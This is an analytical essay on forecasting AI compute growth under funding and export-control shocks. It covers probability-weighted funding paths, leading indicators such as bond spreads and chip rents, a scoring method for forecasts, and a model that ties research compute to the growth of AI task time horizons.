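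A full distribution also needs an error range around each path. If each path has an 80% chance of being right to within a factor of 1.3, the combined 80% range for year three is about 520 to 1,860 units. There is only about an 11% chance that the stock will be near the average, between 900 and 1,200 units. Publishing the three paths with their probabilities is therefore better than publishing a single number.

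Even a pessimist should expect little change in the first year. Nvidia had record revenue in its quarter to October and forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, up from $115.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Investors also favour data centres close to completion, according to a credit strategist quoted in KSL's *Private credit roundup*. In Malaysia, which the export rule affects most, an analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects chip orders for sites under construction to hold up for another six to twelve months (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026)).

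The effect on the largest training run comes even later. If we apply the same probabilities to the forecasts for a developer of OpenAI's size, its expected largest run falls by about 8% at the end of 2028 and about 22% at the end of 2029. The 8% change is too small to matter, because the baseline range for 2028 spans a factor of ten.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities, but forecasts of borrowing give some idea of them. JPMorgan expects about $5.5 trillion of AI capital spending by 2030, three quarters of it funded by debt, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026). That implies about $1 trillion of borrowing a year. Bank of America expects AI companies to issue only $685 billion of debt in 2027 and $531 billion in 2028 (UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026)). The two banks may define AI debt differently, but if both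 are roughly right, the industry will have to find several hundred billion dollars a year elsewhere or build less. A 50% chance of some kind of cut doesn't seem too high.

This calculation applies the export rule separately to each funding path. The largest loss that Jefferies forecast for Nvidia was about 14% of its data centre revenue, and the calculation assumes that all chip sellers lose the same share. If funding holds, other buyers take the chips, so the rule doesn't change the stock. If spending stays flat or halves, the assumption is that nobody takes them, so additions fall by 14% from year two. The expected stock in year three is then 30% below the path without shocks, compared with 28% before including the export rule. Subtracting 14% from additions on every path, as if the shocks were independent, would give 36%.

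### Indicators, from fastest to slowest

Each time below is how long an indicator takes to change visibly after a loss of confidence. These times are judgements, like the delays in the funding forecast.

| Indicator | Time to react | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bond spreads | Days | Spending that companies fund from their own cash |
| Chip rental prices | Weeks | Long contracts, and whether supply or demand has moved |
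| Quarterly capex | Three months to a year | How much computing the money buys |
| Chip sales | Nine months to two years | A fall in new orders while sellers work through a backlog |
| Sites switched on | One to three years | Small sites, and who uses the chips |

A spread is the extra yield that a bond pays over a safe benchmark, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* analysed 110 bonds over the three months to early December. Spreads widened by a median of 118 basis points on bonds for data centre projects, 178 on Oracle's bonds and 557 on CoreWeave's, but only 15 on those of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. An extra 15 basis points on $10 billion of new debt costs $15 million a year, which would not make any of the four cancel a data centre. A forecaster should therefore watch the spreads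 of these four and treat CoreWeave's as a warning about neoclouds. CoreWeave's bond yields overstate even its own difficulties, because it expected to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan, secured with Nvidia chips.

Rental prices are noisy, and sources often disagree about them. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% between January and late October. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% from the same data, apparently by reporting the premium over expected depreciation as a price rise. It also reports that some rents fell by about 23% early in the year, when another series showed them rising.

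Rents weakened in November. The hourly price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19, and the head of the company that compiles the price index said that Asian operators were trying to sell spare capacity to American buyers (The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026)). But the price had started falling in October, before the rule came out. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centres, cut its short-term prices for small clusters by 20–35%, according to a SemiAnalysis report summarised in IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). Rents would fall if export rules displaced Chinese tenants, but also if American developers had less money. If export rules are the cause, rents should fall most in Asia and chip orders should hold up, whereas a funding shortage should reduce orders too.

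Capex is the most informative of the five because it records what the largest buyers actually spent. Its main weakness in 2026 is inflation. When memory costs several times as much as a year earlier, a company can spend more and still receive fewer chips.

Chip sales avoid some of that problem if analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does. Nvidia also splits its sales by type of customer. In the quarter to October, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products, 71% more than a year earlier, and all other customers bought $47.5 billion, 195% more. The other customers include the neoclouds, so a funding problem should appear in that group's purchases first. This group accounts for 44% of the total, so a problem there would matter more than CoreWeave's small share of capex suggests.

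New data centre sites are the slowest sign to appear, and the records of them are incomplete. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites in its data centre explorer accounted for 44% of the world's AI compute.

For the export rule, Natixis suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, American licences for Chinese tenants, cancelled leases, and whether American hyperscalers take over the space that Chinese tenants leave.

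Each new sign should change the probabilities according to how much more likely it is on one path than on another. Suppose a hyperscaler announces in February that it will cut capex because borrowing has become too expensive. If such an announcement is 10% likely if no general cut is coming, 40% likely if spending will stay flat and 80% likely if it will halve, the probabilities of those paths move from 50%, 35% and 15% to 16%, 45% and 39%. The expected stock in year three drops from 28% below the no-cut path to about 50% below. Another jump in CoreWeave's spread is likely on all three paths, so it should hardly change the forecast.

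### Common errors

Counting announcements as spending usually produces totals larger than the supply of chips or power. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports a minister saying that Malaysia has 117 data centres, but The Business Times describes the same 117 as approved projects, of which 55 are operating. Even a signed contract can fall through. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* cites lawyers who say some customers can end their contracts if a data centre opens 180 days late.

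If sales stopped tomorrow, a stock such as the world's installed compute would stay where it was, while a flow such as quarterly revenue would drop to zero. A forecaster who has the world's compute shrink as soon as orders fall has confused the two. Comparing Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments directly with its current revenue is the same mistake. The commitments equal more than nine months of revenue at the current rate, but the company will pay them over several years.

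In the worked example, the stock still grows 1.84x in the first year of flat spending, because the old chips keep running. Treating spending's share of past growth as causal would give a lower forecast. Spending accounts for about 78% of recent growth in training compute, so flat budgets would be expected to leave 22% of the growth, or about 1.4x a year.

It is a mistake to treat a shortage as permanent and forecast no price or date at which it ends. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. By November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown only 2.6x. Better use of the same chips had relieved part of the shortage. The opposite mistake is to take a few weeks of falling rents as proof that demand has disappeared.

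### Scoring a forecast without disclosed training compute

The compute used in the largest training run of 2028 may never become public. Forecasters who want to learn from the result should therefore also forecast quantities that outsiders can estimate, and state in advance which source they will use to check each one and on what date.

The world's stock of chips is the best check on the forecast. By the end of 2028, the three funding paths differ enough that an estimate of chip sales can show which came closest. The size of the largest single site is another useful check, and Epoch AI dates each new record, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Developers' spending on compute is a third, if the forecaster allows for changes in rental prices.

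None of these shows what share of its chips a developer used for one run. If the forecast of the stock was right but the run was much smaller than expected, the error is probably in the assumed share. If the stock and share estimates were wrong in opposite directions, the total could be accurate only because the errors cancelled out.

When an estimate of the run does appear, an interval score works well for an 80% range:

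score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

Both distances are in powers of ten, and a lower score is better. The width adds to the score, so a forecaster can't score well just by giving a very wide range. The baseline range for the end of 2028, from 7 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, has a width of 1.0. It scores 1.0 if the true value falls inside the range and 2.5 if the run used 10²⁹ FLOP.

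If the true value is uncertain, the forecaster can score the forecast against each plausible value and average the scores. Suppose analysts think the run was equally likely to have used 1.7 × 10²⁸, 5 × 10²⁸ or 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The scores are 1.0, 1.0 and 4.3, which average 2.1. The forecaster can then score a simple extension of the trend in the same way to see whether the extra work improved the forecast.

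A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the scenario probabilities were right. If spending halves, a forecaster who gave that a 15% chance wasn't necessarily wrong. It takes many forecasts to find out whether events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time.

### From compute to capabilities

Many people want a compute forecast to help them predict what AI models will be able to do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link compute to capability through the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long they take humans. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

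Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and that good ideas get harder to find. After a short adjustment, this gives

growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth of compute for experiments

growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

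Here λ measures how much extra compute speeds up the search for ideas, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and e is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Research compute includes experiments and training but not serving customers. The second equation assumes that experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate. If e, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

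In the equations, compute is the only scarce input to research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. Compute and the time horizon of OpenAI's models both grew roughly exponentially, at about the same rate.

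They then used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to test whether e is constant. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, or 95% with an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the compute. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

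The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows after about 2028. Under this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

As a first check, adding human researchers to the equations made little difference to the results. Halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. A second check, allowing for diminishing returns to compute, mattered much more and increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

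The fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth is the weakest part of the argument. Both quantities grew steadily throughout the period, so we can't tell from the history what happens when one of them slows. The same problem arises with Moore's law and Wright's law for chip costs. The Llama and Qwen test compares models with different amounts of compute, but it tests only e, not whether algorithms would improve more slowly if developers had less compute for experiments. If algorithms kept improving at the 3.5x a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, halving the growth of training compute from 4x a year would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter.

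The ratio may also have risen already. Barron's reports that models began improving much faster at the end of 2025. Compute growth doesn't seem to have sped up to match, since Epoch AI's estimates show no acceleration in chip sales. This is weak evidence, because Barron's gives no measurement of the improvement and many of those chips are used to serve customers rather than for research.

The table shows how much the ratio matters. It uses the chip stock's growth in year three of the funding example and assumes research compute grows at the same rate. A ratio of 1 corresponds to the nearly equal slopes in OpenAI's history.

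| Funding path | Growth of compute | Horizon doubles every (ratio 1) | Horizon doubles every (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 2.5x a year | 9 months | 6 months |
| Spending flat | 1.64x a year | 17 months | 11 months |
| Spending halved | 1.41x a year | 24 months | 16 months |

Raising the ratio to 1.5 offsets a large part of the funding shock. Developers could offset more by moving chips from customers to research.

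A proper test needs a developer whose compute growth slows sharply while other developers' compute keeps growing, and the export rule may provide one. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects its development cycles to double to at least 12 months if it loses all access to compute abroad, according to a Reuters report summarised in Boursorama's *Selon Fitch, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques vont ralentir*. If the ratio is fixed, growth in the time horizons of Chinese models should then slow in proportion to growth in their developers' compute. Distillation would make the result harder to interpret, because it lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for.
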